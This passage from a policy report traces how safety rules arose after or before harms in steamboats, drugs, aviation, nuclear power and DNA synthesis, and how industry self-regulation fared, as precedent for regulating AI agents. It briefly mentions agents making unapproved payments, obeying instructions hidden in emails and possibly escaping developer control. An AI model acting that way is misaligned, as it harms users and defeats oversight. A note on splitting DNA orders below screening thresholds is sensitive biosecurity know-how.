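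Midair collisions continued after the Act, including one between two airliners over New York City in December 1960 that killed 134 people. But the new agency could respond to much smaller events than Congress did. In February 1959, a Pan Am jet dived from 35,000 to 6,000 feet over the Atlantic while the captain was out of the cockpit. Nobody died, but by April the FAA was strictly enforcing a rule that crews had often ignored, requiring them to stay at their stations. This fits Peters and Hogwood's finding that government activity on a problem stays higher after public concern has peaked.

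### The two clocks

The table gives the time to each rule from the technology's arrival, from an early harm or close call, and from the later disaster usually credited with prompting the rule.

| Rule | From the technology's arrival | From an earlier harm | From the disaster usually credited | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat Act, 1838 | 31 years | 14 years (Aetna) | 10 weeks (Moselle) | No detectable effect |
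| Steamboat Act, 1852 | 45 years | 28 years (Aetna) | Up to 8 months (accidents of 1852) | Yes, beyond the existing trend |
| Drug Act, 1938 | More than 32 years | At least 5 years (harmful products in an FDA exhibit of 1933) | About 8 months (elixir) | Partly; thalidomide never won approval |
| Drug amendments, 1962 | More than 56 years | About 4 years (first birth defects) | 11 months (thalidomide's withdrawal) | Disputed |
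| Ship radio laws, 1912 | About 12 years | 3½ years (Republic) | 14 and 17 weeks (Titanic) | Probably, but without a good measure |
| Safety at sea convention, in force 1933 | About 95 years | 24 years (Republic) | Nearly 21 years (Titanic) | Not comparable with the national laws |
| Federal Aviation Act, 1958 | More than 32 years | About 8 years (collisions from 1950) | 26 months (Grand Canyon) | Partly; collisions continued |

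The arrival dates involve some judgment. Commercial steamboats date from 1807, ship radio from about 1900 and regular Atlantic steamers from 1838. Medicines and aircraft have no clear starting point, so the table starts from the first federal laws on them, in 1906 and 1926, which understates the wait.

The choice of which disaster to measure from makes a larger difference. Congress seems to have acted faster when the interval starts at the Moselle or the Titanic than when it starts at the earlier Aetna or Republic. The shorter intervals mostly measure how long Congress took to finish laws that people had already been arguing about for years.

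In nearly every case, somebody had done much of the drafting before the disaster. The Senate had passed its steamboat bill before the Moselle exploded. Drug bills had been before Congress for over four years when the elixir went on sale, and the radio bills were well advanced when the Titanic sank. The aviation Act came 26 months after the Grand Canyon crash of June 1956, when Congress had hearings but no agreed plan, and three months after May 1958, when it had Curtis's plan and a commitment to act on it. Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict this, although the two years of preparation were partly a response to the Grand Canyon crash.

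A rule can also fail because the technology to comply with it isn't ready. American regulators required flight recorders on some airliners in 1941, then dropped the rule in 1944 because wartime shortages prevented proper maintenance. They reissued the requirement in 1947 but withdrew it in 1948, a day before it was due to take effect, because nobody could supply a reliable device. Flight recorders became a lasting requirement only with the rule of August 1957.

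### Disasters that changed little

Congress didn't overhaul steamboat law until 1871, six years after the worst steamboat explosion. The Sultana blew up on the Mississippi in April 1865 with more than 2,000 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons. Estimates of the deaths range from about 1,100 to 1,800. Design World attributes the explosion to low water in the boilers and heavy overloading, which made the boat sway and threw water onto overheated metal. It also says there were no uniform boiler standards at the time, but the 1852 Act had been in force for more than a decade.

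That Act may be part of the explanation. The Sultana's overcrowding looked like a failure to follow rules, so the need for new ones was less obvious. The country was also preoccupied with the end of the Civil War and President Lincoln's assassination, and the victims had no organization to press their case.

In April 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertilizer store in West, Texas, killing 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its rules on chemical accidents in January 2017, nearly four years later. The next administration rescinded most of the new requirements in 2019, and the one after that restored several in 2024. Neither the 2017 nor the 2024 rule added ammonium nitrate to the list of covered chemicals. The EPA had issued the 2017 rule under its existing powers, not a new statute, so a new administration could reverse it without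 asking Congress.

In September 2017, the credit bureau Equifax disclosed a breach that exposed the personal data of about 147 million people. Congress made credit freezes free in 2018, and Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle government claims and compensate consumers. Regulators also extended or strengthened some existing security rules for financial companies. But Congress passed no general law on data security. Few victims could trace a particular loss to Equifax, so the harm was spread out and hard to picture. Legislators also disagreed about whether a federal law should displace stronger state laws, and they still disagreed after public attention had faded.

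Many failures of AI agents would be just as scattered, so Equifax is probably a closer precedent for them than the Titanic is.

### What these histories can and can't show

Famous disasters that were followed by laws are a biased sample. Suppose an industry has 100 disasters, 10 of which each lead to a law, and another 40 laws pass without any disaster. A historian who collects only the disasters that led to laws will have 10 cases that all seem to show that laws come only after disasters. But only 10% of the disasters led to a law, and only 20% of the laws followed a disaster.

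Looking at one industry's disasters, including those that no law followed, gives a better idea of how often rules come soon after harm. Congress passed a major steamboat law within a year of the Moselle explosion and within a year of the accidents of 1852. It passed none within a year of the Aetna, Helen McGregor or Sultana disasters, or of the fire on the Lexington, which killed 139 people in Long Island Sound in 1840, according to the New England Historical Society. Laws followed two of the six within a year, and even this list includes only accidents that historians remember.

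When accidents are frequent, the fact that a law followed one is very weak evidence that the accident led to it. Multiplying the explosion rates in Langlois and colleagues by the traffic gives between 5 and 17 explosions a year on the western rivers from 1838 to 1852. A steamboat law passed on almost any date would therefore have come within months of an explosion, whether or not the explosion had anything to do with it. Aviation had 65 collisions in six years, or about one every five weeks. Timing will be equally weak evidence about rules for AI agents if their incidents become as common.

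These cases show that a legislature can pass a binding rule within two to four months of a disaster if a bill is ready, though the rule may be as weak as the 1838 Act. They can't show how often a disaster is necessary, because some of the rules might have passed anyway. The Radio Ship Act of 1910 is an exception to the claim that binding rules come only after disasters, since it followed a collision in which radio helped save nearly everyone.

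The strongest evidence that a harm influenced a law is a change in the bill's text afterward. After the elixir deaths, legislators added a safety check that no earlier version of the drug bill had contained. By contrast, the radio bill reached the Senate before the Titanic sank and later became law with changes that Howeth describes as relatively minor in most respects.

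## Have safety rules ever come before serious harm?

The radio law of 1910 still came only after a shipwreck, though nearly everyone survived. Of four other sets of American rules that might have come before harm, those for recombinant DNA research and nuclear power are fairly good examples. The aviation law came after many deaths, and the rules on selling synthetic DNA came early but had little force until 2026.

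### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By 1973 they could insert this DNA into the bacterium E. coli, which copied it. E. coli lives in the human gut, so some biologists worried that a laboratory strain carrying genes from a tumor virus might get into people and spread.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), a letter to the journal *Science*, Paul Berg and ten other biologists asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only for care with other animal DNA. They wrote that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". No law backed the request, but researchers universally observed the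 moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution. The lowest was ordinary good practice, such as wearing lab coats and not eating at the bench. The highest required air locks, showers at the exit and bacteria that could not spread outside the laboratory. Some experiments stayed off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and growing more than 10 liters of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

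The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American work of this kind, issued guidelines in June 1976. They set a physical and a biological level of containment for each type of experiment. The middle biological level, for example, required E. coli so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. NIH (1976) applied the guidelines to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. It expected everyone else to adopt them, but biologists paid by companies or other federal agencies had no duty to do so.

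NIH started to loosen the guidelines within three years. A revised version took effect in December 1978 and included a procedure for further changes (Congressional Research Service, 1982). NIH had to publish each proposal at least 30 days before its advisory committee met, the committee discussed it in public, and the director decided. NIH relaxed the rules again in 1980. By then, experience had shown that the dangers were minimal, as many scientists had expected.

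There was probably no disaster for the guidelines to prevent, but they do show that people can restrict a technology before it has hurt anyone and lift the restrictions as evidence comes in. They also show how hard it is to turn such rules into law. In March 1977, a federal committee recommended legislation that would also cover private research, but Congress never passed any. The National Library of Medicine says that state and local proposals failed as well, but Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance in 1977 that made the guidelines binding on everyone in the city.

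### Did Asilomar restrain only academics?

A skeptic can say that Asilomar was an easy case. The people who stopped work were mostly academics who depended on grants, many of them from NIH, and the pause delayed a few experiments by a few months. A company that pauses may lose its market, and NIH could not enforce its rules on companies by withdrawing grants they didn't have.

The race to make human insulin in bacteria gives this objection some support. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard had to take its experiment to a high-containment laboratory in England because the rules for working with human DNA were so strict. The company Genentech and its academic partners made human insulin first, using a gene they had built chemically, a method the guidelines restricted far less. This method was arguably safer, since a gene built from scratch carries no unknown stretches of human DNA, but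 the rules still burdened one competitor more than the other.

But academics also race, for priority and prizes. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, which was trying to clone the rat insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. Most laboratories complied despite the temptation to cut corners. Scientists also observed the 1974 moratorium before NIH had attached any condition to its grants, including in countries where NIH had little influence.

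That answers part of the objection. Everyone paused together for about seven months, so hardly anyone fell behind their rivals. In the two-firm game described earlier, this is the outcome in which both firms are careful, and the scientists reached it without the threat of a penalty. But nobody knows whether they would have kept to the pause for five years, or if a lot of money had been at stake. The Asilomar participants warned that serious problems might arise once industry, medicine and agriculture used the technique on a large scale.

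### Licenses for nuclear reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is a stronger precedent because it bound companies. It ended the government's monopoly on reactors but required private firms to get a permit from the Atomic Energy Commission before building one and a license before operating it. The first full-scale American nuclear power station started up in 1957. The first serious accident at a commercial reactor came in 1966, when some of the fuel melted at the Fermi 1 plant near Detroit without injuring anyone.

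The rule came before harm from commercial reactors but after other nuclear technology had caused harm, so legislators already had evidence of the hazard. Atomic bombs had killed well over 100,000 people in Japan, radiation accidents had killed two scientists at Los Alamos, and a Canadian research reactor had been badly damaged in 1952.

The starting point was also unusual. The government already controlled the technology and owned the fuel, so a license relaxed a ban, and no existing business stood to lose by it. By contrast, companies already sell AI agents, so requiring a license would take away a freedom they now have.

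The licensing system was weakest on independence, because Congress had told the Commission to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. In 1956 the Commission let construction of Fermi 1 begin even though its safety advisers doubted there was enough information to show that the reactor could run safely on that site. Congress did not separate the two jobs until 1974. The industry created its own inspectorate only after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

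### The aviation law that the industry wanted

The Air Commerce Act of May 1926 required licenses for commercial pilots and inspections of their aircraft, and it let the Commerce Department set air traffic rules. Manufacturers and operators had spent years lobbying for it because they thought people would not fly, insurers would not cover aircraft and banks would not lend until somebody kept unsafe pilots out of the air.

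It came early for the airlines, which carried few passengers at the time, but only after many deaths elsewhere in aviation. In 1908, Thomas Selfridge became the first passenger to die in an airplane crash. Around 30 of the Post Office's airmail pilots had died since 1918, and traveling stunt fliers had killed themselves, their customers and spectators. There is no reliable total, partly because no federal agency yet had the job of investigating civil crashes.

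A disaster also drew attention to aviation safety shortly before the Act passed. The Navy airship Shenandoah broke up over Ohio in September 1925, killing 14 people. President Coolidge then appointed a board to study aviation, and it recommended federal regulation of civil flying. The Act counts against the claim that rules come only after a disaster that harms the public, but it fits the broader claim that they come after harm. It also left many problems for later aviation laws to fix.

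### Synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA from companies that build it to a specified sequence. In 2002 researchers showed that they could make live poliovirus from such DNA, without starting from an existing virus. No one is known to have used purchased DNA in an attack, so every rule on these sales has come before the harm it is meant to prevent.

The companies acted first. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how one firm, Blue Heron, tested screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001. In June 2006 a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company name to buy a short piece of smallpox DNA and had it sent to a house in London. That summer seven firms formed a consortium, partly to head off badly drafted laws and partly to have sound regulation in place before anything went wrong. The consortium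 depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

In 2009 gene synthesis firms disagreed about how to screen orders. A group of five German companies favored having experts review suspicious orders, which was thorough but expensive. Two of the largest manufacturers proposed an automatic check against a list of worrying sequences that they would keep updating, which was faster and cheaper but less comprehensive. Critics attacked the cheaper method, and its backers withdrew it within months. That November the same two manufacturers and three other firms founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agreed to compare every order with databases of dangerous pathogens, have an expert examine possible matches, check customers and keep records for eight years. Competition did not lower the standard, perhaps because the rivals could see each other's proposals and a scandal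 would have hurt them all.

Voluntary government guidance followed in October 2010. It left out short single strands of DNA because they are harder to turn into a pathogen and screening them would have burdened their makers more. Epstein and colleagues cite a 2015 review that found widespread voluntary compliance.

Even a common practice leaves gaps if a bad customer needs only one careless seller. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants mandatory screening, reports that recent tests found several US companies that would ship fragments of dangerous viruses to home addresses without asking any questions. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out a strategy for the field in which getting more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers is still a target for 2030.

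The careful firms asked for a mandate because rivals who skipped the checks could undercut them, but Congress did not act. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. Their list includes reports, letters, bills and executive orders, but no federal statute.

Binding rules finally came on September 30, 2026, when California's governor signed a law covering every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the state, whoever the customer is. The law allows penalties of up to $5,000 a day (GovBuddy, *AB 1864*, 2026). But it relies on companies to attest to their own compliance, and it ties them to a 2024 federal framework that the White House replaced five weeks after the signing.

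The replacement came on November 5, 15 months late. It requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. NIST will verify the screening tools and test them with simulated attacks. Researchers who violate the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and a violation can count against their whole institution. Full enforcement begins in October 2027.

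The policy does not cover private buyers, and a later administration can revise it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, also warns that an attacker could order many DNA pieces shorter than 50 units from different suppliers and join them. Bills in both chambers of Congress would cover the private market. The Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would have the Commerce Department write binding rules.

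The table applies the four tests of an effective rule to each case.

| Rule | Covers those who matter? | Changed behavior? | Independent check? | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Most academics, no private firms | Yes | Partly, by NIH and local committees | Loss of grants |
| Reactor licensing, 1954 | Yes | Yes | By an agency that also promoted the industry | Loss of license, prosecution |
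| Air Commerce Act, 1926 | Most commercial fliers | Yes | Yes | Fines, loss of license |
| DNA firms' protocol, 2009 | Members only | Yes | No | None in law |
| California DNA law, 2026 | All who make or sell in the state | Too early to tell | No, firms attest for themselves | Up to $5,000 a day |
| Federal DNA policy, 2026 | Only suppliers to federally funded buyers | Too early to tell | Yes, by NIST | Loss of funding |

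Reactor licensing comes closest to passing all four tests while also preceding the harm it addressed. These cases are a biased sample too, because people remember them for the early action. They show that early rules are possible, but not how common they are.

### What made early rules possible, and whether AI has it

The rule-makers usually had few organizations to deal with. Only a handful of companies could build a reactor, and five firms were enough to start the DNA consortium. Aviation was the exception because it had hundreds of independent fliers. Frontier AI is only partly concentrated. Models from three companies run almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued, but many more firms turn those models into products, and some developers release models that anyone can download and run. A rule for agents that binds only the largest developers would leave out these others,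 just as a DNA protocol that binds only its members leaves out non-members.

In these cases, government agencies also had leverage that didn't depend on a new criminal law. NIH controlled grants, and the Atomic Energy Commission controlled the fuel. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA are federally funded, so the White House could influence sellers by setting conditions on their customers' funding, without waiting for Congress. Frontier AI differs most from these cases here, because private investors and customers pay for most of it. A government that set conditions only on its own purchases would reach a much smaller part of the market.

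Experts could describe the hazard in advance, although they didn't have to be right about it. The Asilomar scientists overestimated theirs but still produced a workable rule, because they agreed on what might go wrong and which barriers would stop it. DNA companies had an even easier task, since the law already listed the pathogens and toxins to look for. Rule-makers could act now on some dangers from AI agents that are almost as easy to specify, such as a payment the user never approved or an instruction hidden in an email. But experts disagree about how likely an agent is to escape its developer's control and which test would reveal that danger, and they have no list to check against. Lists also become outdated, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that AI tools could design dangerous sequences that get past list-based screening.

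The industries also had a commercial reason to want public trust. Airlines needed passengers, and the DNA firms feared that one scandal would lead to a clumsy law that applied to all of them. AI companies have a similar reason, at least where their own customers could get hurt. The DNA case suggests that this motive isn't enough for every firm. It persuaded the leading firms to adopt a serious protocol before any attack, and even to ask for regulation. But firms that preferred to save the money stayed out, and 17 years later Congress still hadn't made them join.

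## When does an industry police itself well?

Three other industries set up programs to police their members, as the DNA synthesis companies did, but these three acted only after an accident had damaged the reputation of every firm in the business. American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The oil industry created the Center for Offshore Safety in 2010, the year a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 workers.

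| | INPO | Responsible Care, before 2005 | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | Each company inspects itself | Audit firms that the Center accredits and the operator hires |
| Who sees the results | The utility, its insurer and government inspectors; other chief executives see the grades | The trade association | The operator and the regulator |
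| What a bad result costs | Embarrassment, higher premiums, sometimes a shutdown | Pressure from other executives; expulsion in theory | A compulsory plan of repairs, and possible penalties from the regulator |
| Relation to the regulator | Separate, but reports serious problems to it | No formal link | The regulator requires the audits |

### The nuclear operators

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed after the 2010 blowout, studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. It described INPO's inspection teams as having about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for up to two years, and the rest joined for a single inspection of a utility other than their own. A team visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. It spent two weeks studying the plant's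 data, two weeks on site and up to two more reviewing its findings.

INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. At a private meeting once a year, its president revealed all the grades to the chief executives of the 26 utilities, and any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 triggered a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.

Bad grades also cost utilities money, because their mutual insurer could look at the grades and charged better plants lower premiums. The insurer required its customers to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, so a utility that left this nominally voluntary body could have lost its insurance.

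INPO has no legal power to close a plant, and in its early years it relied heavily on a regulator that had that power. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some workers were sleeping on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy the inspectors. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

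In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees draws on well over a hundred interviews to explain why utilities were willing to treat one another like this. Before Three Mile Island, each utility behaved like an "island unto itself". Utilities learned from the accident that one badly run plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, however well the others ran theirs. This gives them a strong reason to put pressure on a careless utility. It doesn't by itself make that utility careful, because much of the damage it risks would fall on others.

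It also helped that utilities mostly sold power in separate territories at regulated prices, so they could lend engineers to one another without helping a competitor. The NRC was also ready to act if persuasion failed. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), quote Rees's later description of the agency as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

Nuclear plants became more reliable. According to INPO, the typical plant in the early 1980s ran at 63% of its capacity and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. About 28 years after INPO's founding, the median plant ran at over 91%, and most plants had none of these shutdowns in a year. Radiation doses and workplace accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

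It is hard to know how much of this improvement came from INPO. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members for comparison. The system has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. INPO and the NRC had both been inspecting the plant for years.

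INPO also keeps its reports from the public. Its officials argued that utilities would be less candid if outsiders could read the results, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The argument is plausible, but in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC didn't publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The public therefore never learned that the NRC thought those problems might affect other plants.

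The regulator could still see INPO's secret reports. GAO reported that since August 1990 the NRC had required its inspectors to read INPO's report on their plant, though they could not keep a copy or base enforcement on it. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, but the NRC had cut back one type of inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work.

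This division of labor is now under strain. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors belonged to INPO's program for suppliers. In July 2026, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO itself (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News, 2026). The newcomers compete with one another and have designs to protect. INPO is drafting nondisclosure agreements so that some of them will talk to it, one of its executives says in an interview (*Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, Gallier, 2026).

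Camacho writes that the NRC's chair has defended a plan for fewer government inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Fewer inspections could weaken the outside pressure on utilities just as companies with no history of cooperation enter the business.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry also wanted to repair its reputation, but its program had much weaker enforcement. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade group, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The program's six codes contained over 100 management practices but no targets for cutting pollution. King and Lenox note that a firm could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress. A board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and at the time of the study the association had never expelled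 a company for falling short.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996 to find out whether members cleaned up faster than other companies. They took each factory's emissions from a federal inventory, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared the total with the amount expected from a factory of its size and type. Dirtier firms were more likely to be members when the program began. Members then improved 0.045 points a year more slowly than non-members, on a scale where the standard deviation, a measure of the spread between firms, was 0.8.

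That gap is small, and it was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that compared each firm with itself over time. But that analysis relied only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. In another comparison, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the program began, while members' rate rose by about 2. Neither result suggests that the program made its members cut pollution faster.

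The main difficulty with such comparisons is that firms chose whether to join. If those with the hardest pollution problems joined for help or for protection from criticism, the program would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with instrumental variables, factors that affect whether a firm joins but shouldn't directly affect pollution at the plant under study. Their data covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. Local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the program without giving that plant any other reason to change.

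With this method, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year. The draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, found no reduction on average and an increase of 7% to 9% in a few versions of the analysis. So the size of any increase is uncertain, but the evidence that membership didn't reduce pollution is fairly consistent.

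The same researchers found a much more favorable result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years and estimated that the program prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a 69.3% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents.

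The larger estimate seems to overstate the benefit. The slides *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* count accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in the hospital. Member plants had more of these than other plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. The benefit appears only after the model adjusts for which firms joined, and it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. For fatal accidents, it isn't significant at either level.

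The model also produces an impossible result. It implies that without the program, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants in total, but 6.70 in the subset that involved chemical processes or breaches of safety standards related to the codes. The matching estimate of 0.66 is probably a better guide. Given the number of accidents members actually had, it would still mean that the program prevented nearly 30% of accidents.

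The slides suggest that the program reduced accidents but not pollution because the two problems gave companies different incentives. An explosion injures a firm's own workers and raises its insurance and liability costs, and managers can often reduce the risk cheaply by focusing more on safety. Many toxic emissions were legal, and cutting them required expensive equipment that brought the firm little in return, since the harm fell mostly on neighbors.

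Membership may even have reduced the pressure to clean up. King and Lenox suggest that an industry program can act as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad firms look alike to outsiders. If the same pattern holds for AI agents, a voluntary code would probably do more to stop them from wasting their users' money than to stop them from exposing strangers' data.

All of this evidence concerns the original Responsible Care program. The latest data in these studies are from 2001, and the program made certification by independent auditors compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

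### The Center for Offshore Safety

The National Commission recommended an institute like INPO for offshore drilling, provided it was independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobbying group. API wrote technical standards that the government often adopted as regulations. One industry representative told the Commission that these standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could easily reach. API had also opposed a rule requiring companies to adopt a complete safety management system. The offshore regulator tried from 1991 to 2009 to introduce such systems but failed, according to *Organizational responses of transnational private regulators after major accidents*.

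The Center for Offshore Safety is nevertheless part of API. Much of its influence comes from the rule that API had resisted, which the government finally adopted in October 2010. A National Academies review of the rule noted that the first version let operators use their own employees to audit their safety systems. A 2013 revision required them to use an accredited audit firm, according to *Latest SEMs News*, a page from BSEE, the offshore regulator. The Center is the only body the government recognizes to accredit those firms, and there were five of them in 2022, World Oil (2022) reported.

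This makes the audits compulsory even for companies that don't belong to the Center. The Center's director has said, "We'd love for everybody to be a member" (*Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, Oil & Gas Journal, 2016). Operators must send the regulator the audit results and a plan to correct any faults, and the regulator can fine them or stop their work.

The arrangement is more independent than the original Responsible Care, but the company still pays its auditor, as boat owners paid the steamboat inspectors of 1838. Accreditation should help, because a careless audit firm could lose the right to do these audits, but the accreditor belongs to the industry's lobby.

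There is little good evidence on whether the Center has made drilling safer. The best argument for stronger public rules offshore predates the Center. The National Commission found that from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in US waters than in European waters, even though many of the same companies worked in both. Differences in the type of work could explain some of this gap, but it still suggests that a company's safety record depends heavily on local rules and habits.

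### Self-regulation that keeps a law away

API's long preference for voluntary practices suggests that companies may regulate themselves to avoid a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) analyzes when this strategy works. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public, and organizing a campaign for it would cost 30. If companies do nothing, a campaign brings a net gain of 70. But if they adopt voluntary measures worth 70, the law would add only 30, which is no more than the campaign would cost, so nobody organizes one.

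Now suppose a disaster makes supporters easier to recruit and cuts the cost of organizing to 10. The law would still add 30, so campaigning for it is worthwhile again. To prevent a campaign, companies have to raise their offer to 90, so the disaster improves the voluntary rules without any law passing.

In this example, forestalling the law doesn't leave the public worse off. People get 70 from the voluntary measures, the same as they would have got from the law after paying for the campaign. Companies benefit if their own measures cost them less than the law would. Maxwell and colleagues also found evidence that companies respond to the threat of regulation. Companies cut their toxic emissions more where membership in conservation groups grew, which they took as a sign that regulation was more likely.

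The outcome is worse if people can't tell what the voluntary measures are worth. If a program appears to deliver 70 but delivers only 40, the campaign still doesn't start, and the public is 30 worse off than with the law. Responsible Care's record on pollution suggests this danger is real. Companies may also cut their offer from 90 back to 70 once the anger fades and organizing becomes difficult again, whereas a law is usually harder to weaken.

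When political opposition blocked rules on coal ash, American power companies relied on a voluntary plan for managing it, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating. The National Commission recounts that in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. A regulation might not have prevented the dam failure, but the voluntary plan had helped remove the pressure to write one.

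### Brokers under a supervisor

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices securities brokers, is the best-known American example of supervised self-regulation, in which a government agency can overrule the industry body. It is also the model for a planned AI body. FINRA is a private nonprofit funded mainly by fees from its members. It took its present form in 2007, but its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), dates from 1939.

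Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA examines its members and can fine or suspend firms and individual brokers. It can also expel a firm, which effectively puts it out of the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules, usually after a period for public comment. The SEC can also change existing rules, hear appeals against penalties and discipline FINRA itself. Anyone can look up a broker's disciplinary record online, whereas the grades that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gives nuclear plants are not public.

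The SEC has used its power over the industry body. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, reported that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices for many large stocks in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at the expense of investors. NASD owned the market and was supposed to police the dealers. In 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to do so, and NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement.

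Supervision has also failed, and a second regulator helps little if both overlook the same evidence. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member for decades while he ran a fraud that cost his clients more than $17 billion. FINRA later said the fraud took place in his investment advice business, which was outside its authority. The SEC did have authority but also missed the fraud, despite repeated and detailed warnings. FINRA had less excuse in the case of Allen Stanford, who ran a $7 billion fraud, because a 2009 internal review found that several sources had warned it about him between 2003 and 2005.

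Courts may also limit how much power a private body can use on its own. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision.

Purely voluntary supervision has a worse record in finance. In 2004 the SEC began a voluntary program that let large investment banks do much of their own risk assessment. Bear Stearns and other banks then badly misjudged the risk of a fall in house prices. The SEC's chairman called the program "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008.

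### The conditions for success

Self-regulation seems to work well only when staying out has serious consequences. Brokers can't legally do business with the public without joining FINRA, and a utility that left INPO would have trouble getting insurance. A chemical company could leave Responsible Care and lose little more than its membership of a trade group. Staying out of the DNA protocol also had few consequences.

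The inspectors need to be independent of the company they inspect and know the technology as well as its employees do. INPO gets this expertise by borrowing engineers from the industry and matching industry salaries, which a government agency usually can't afford. But the borrowed engineers eventually return to the industry, and INPO's board consists mainly of utility executives. The National Commission notes that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether a body that the industry pays for can be impartial.

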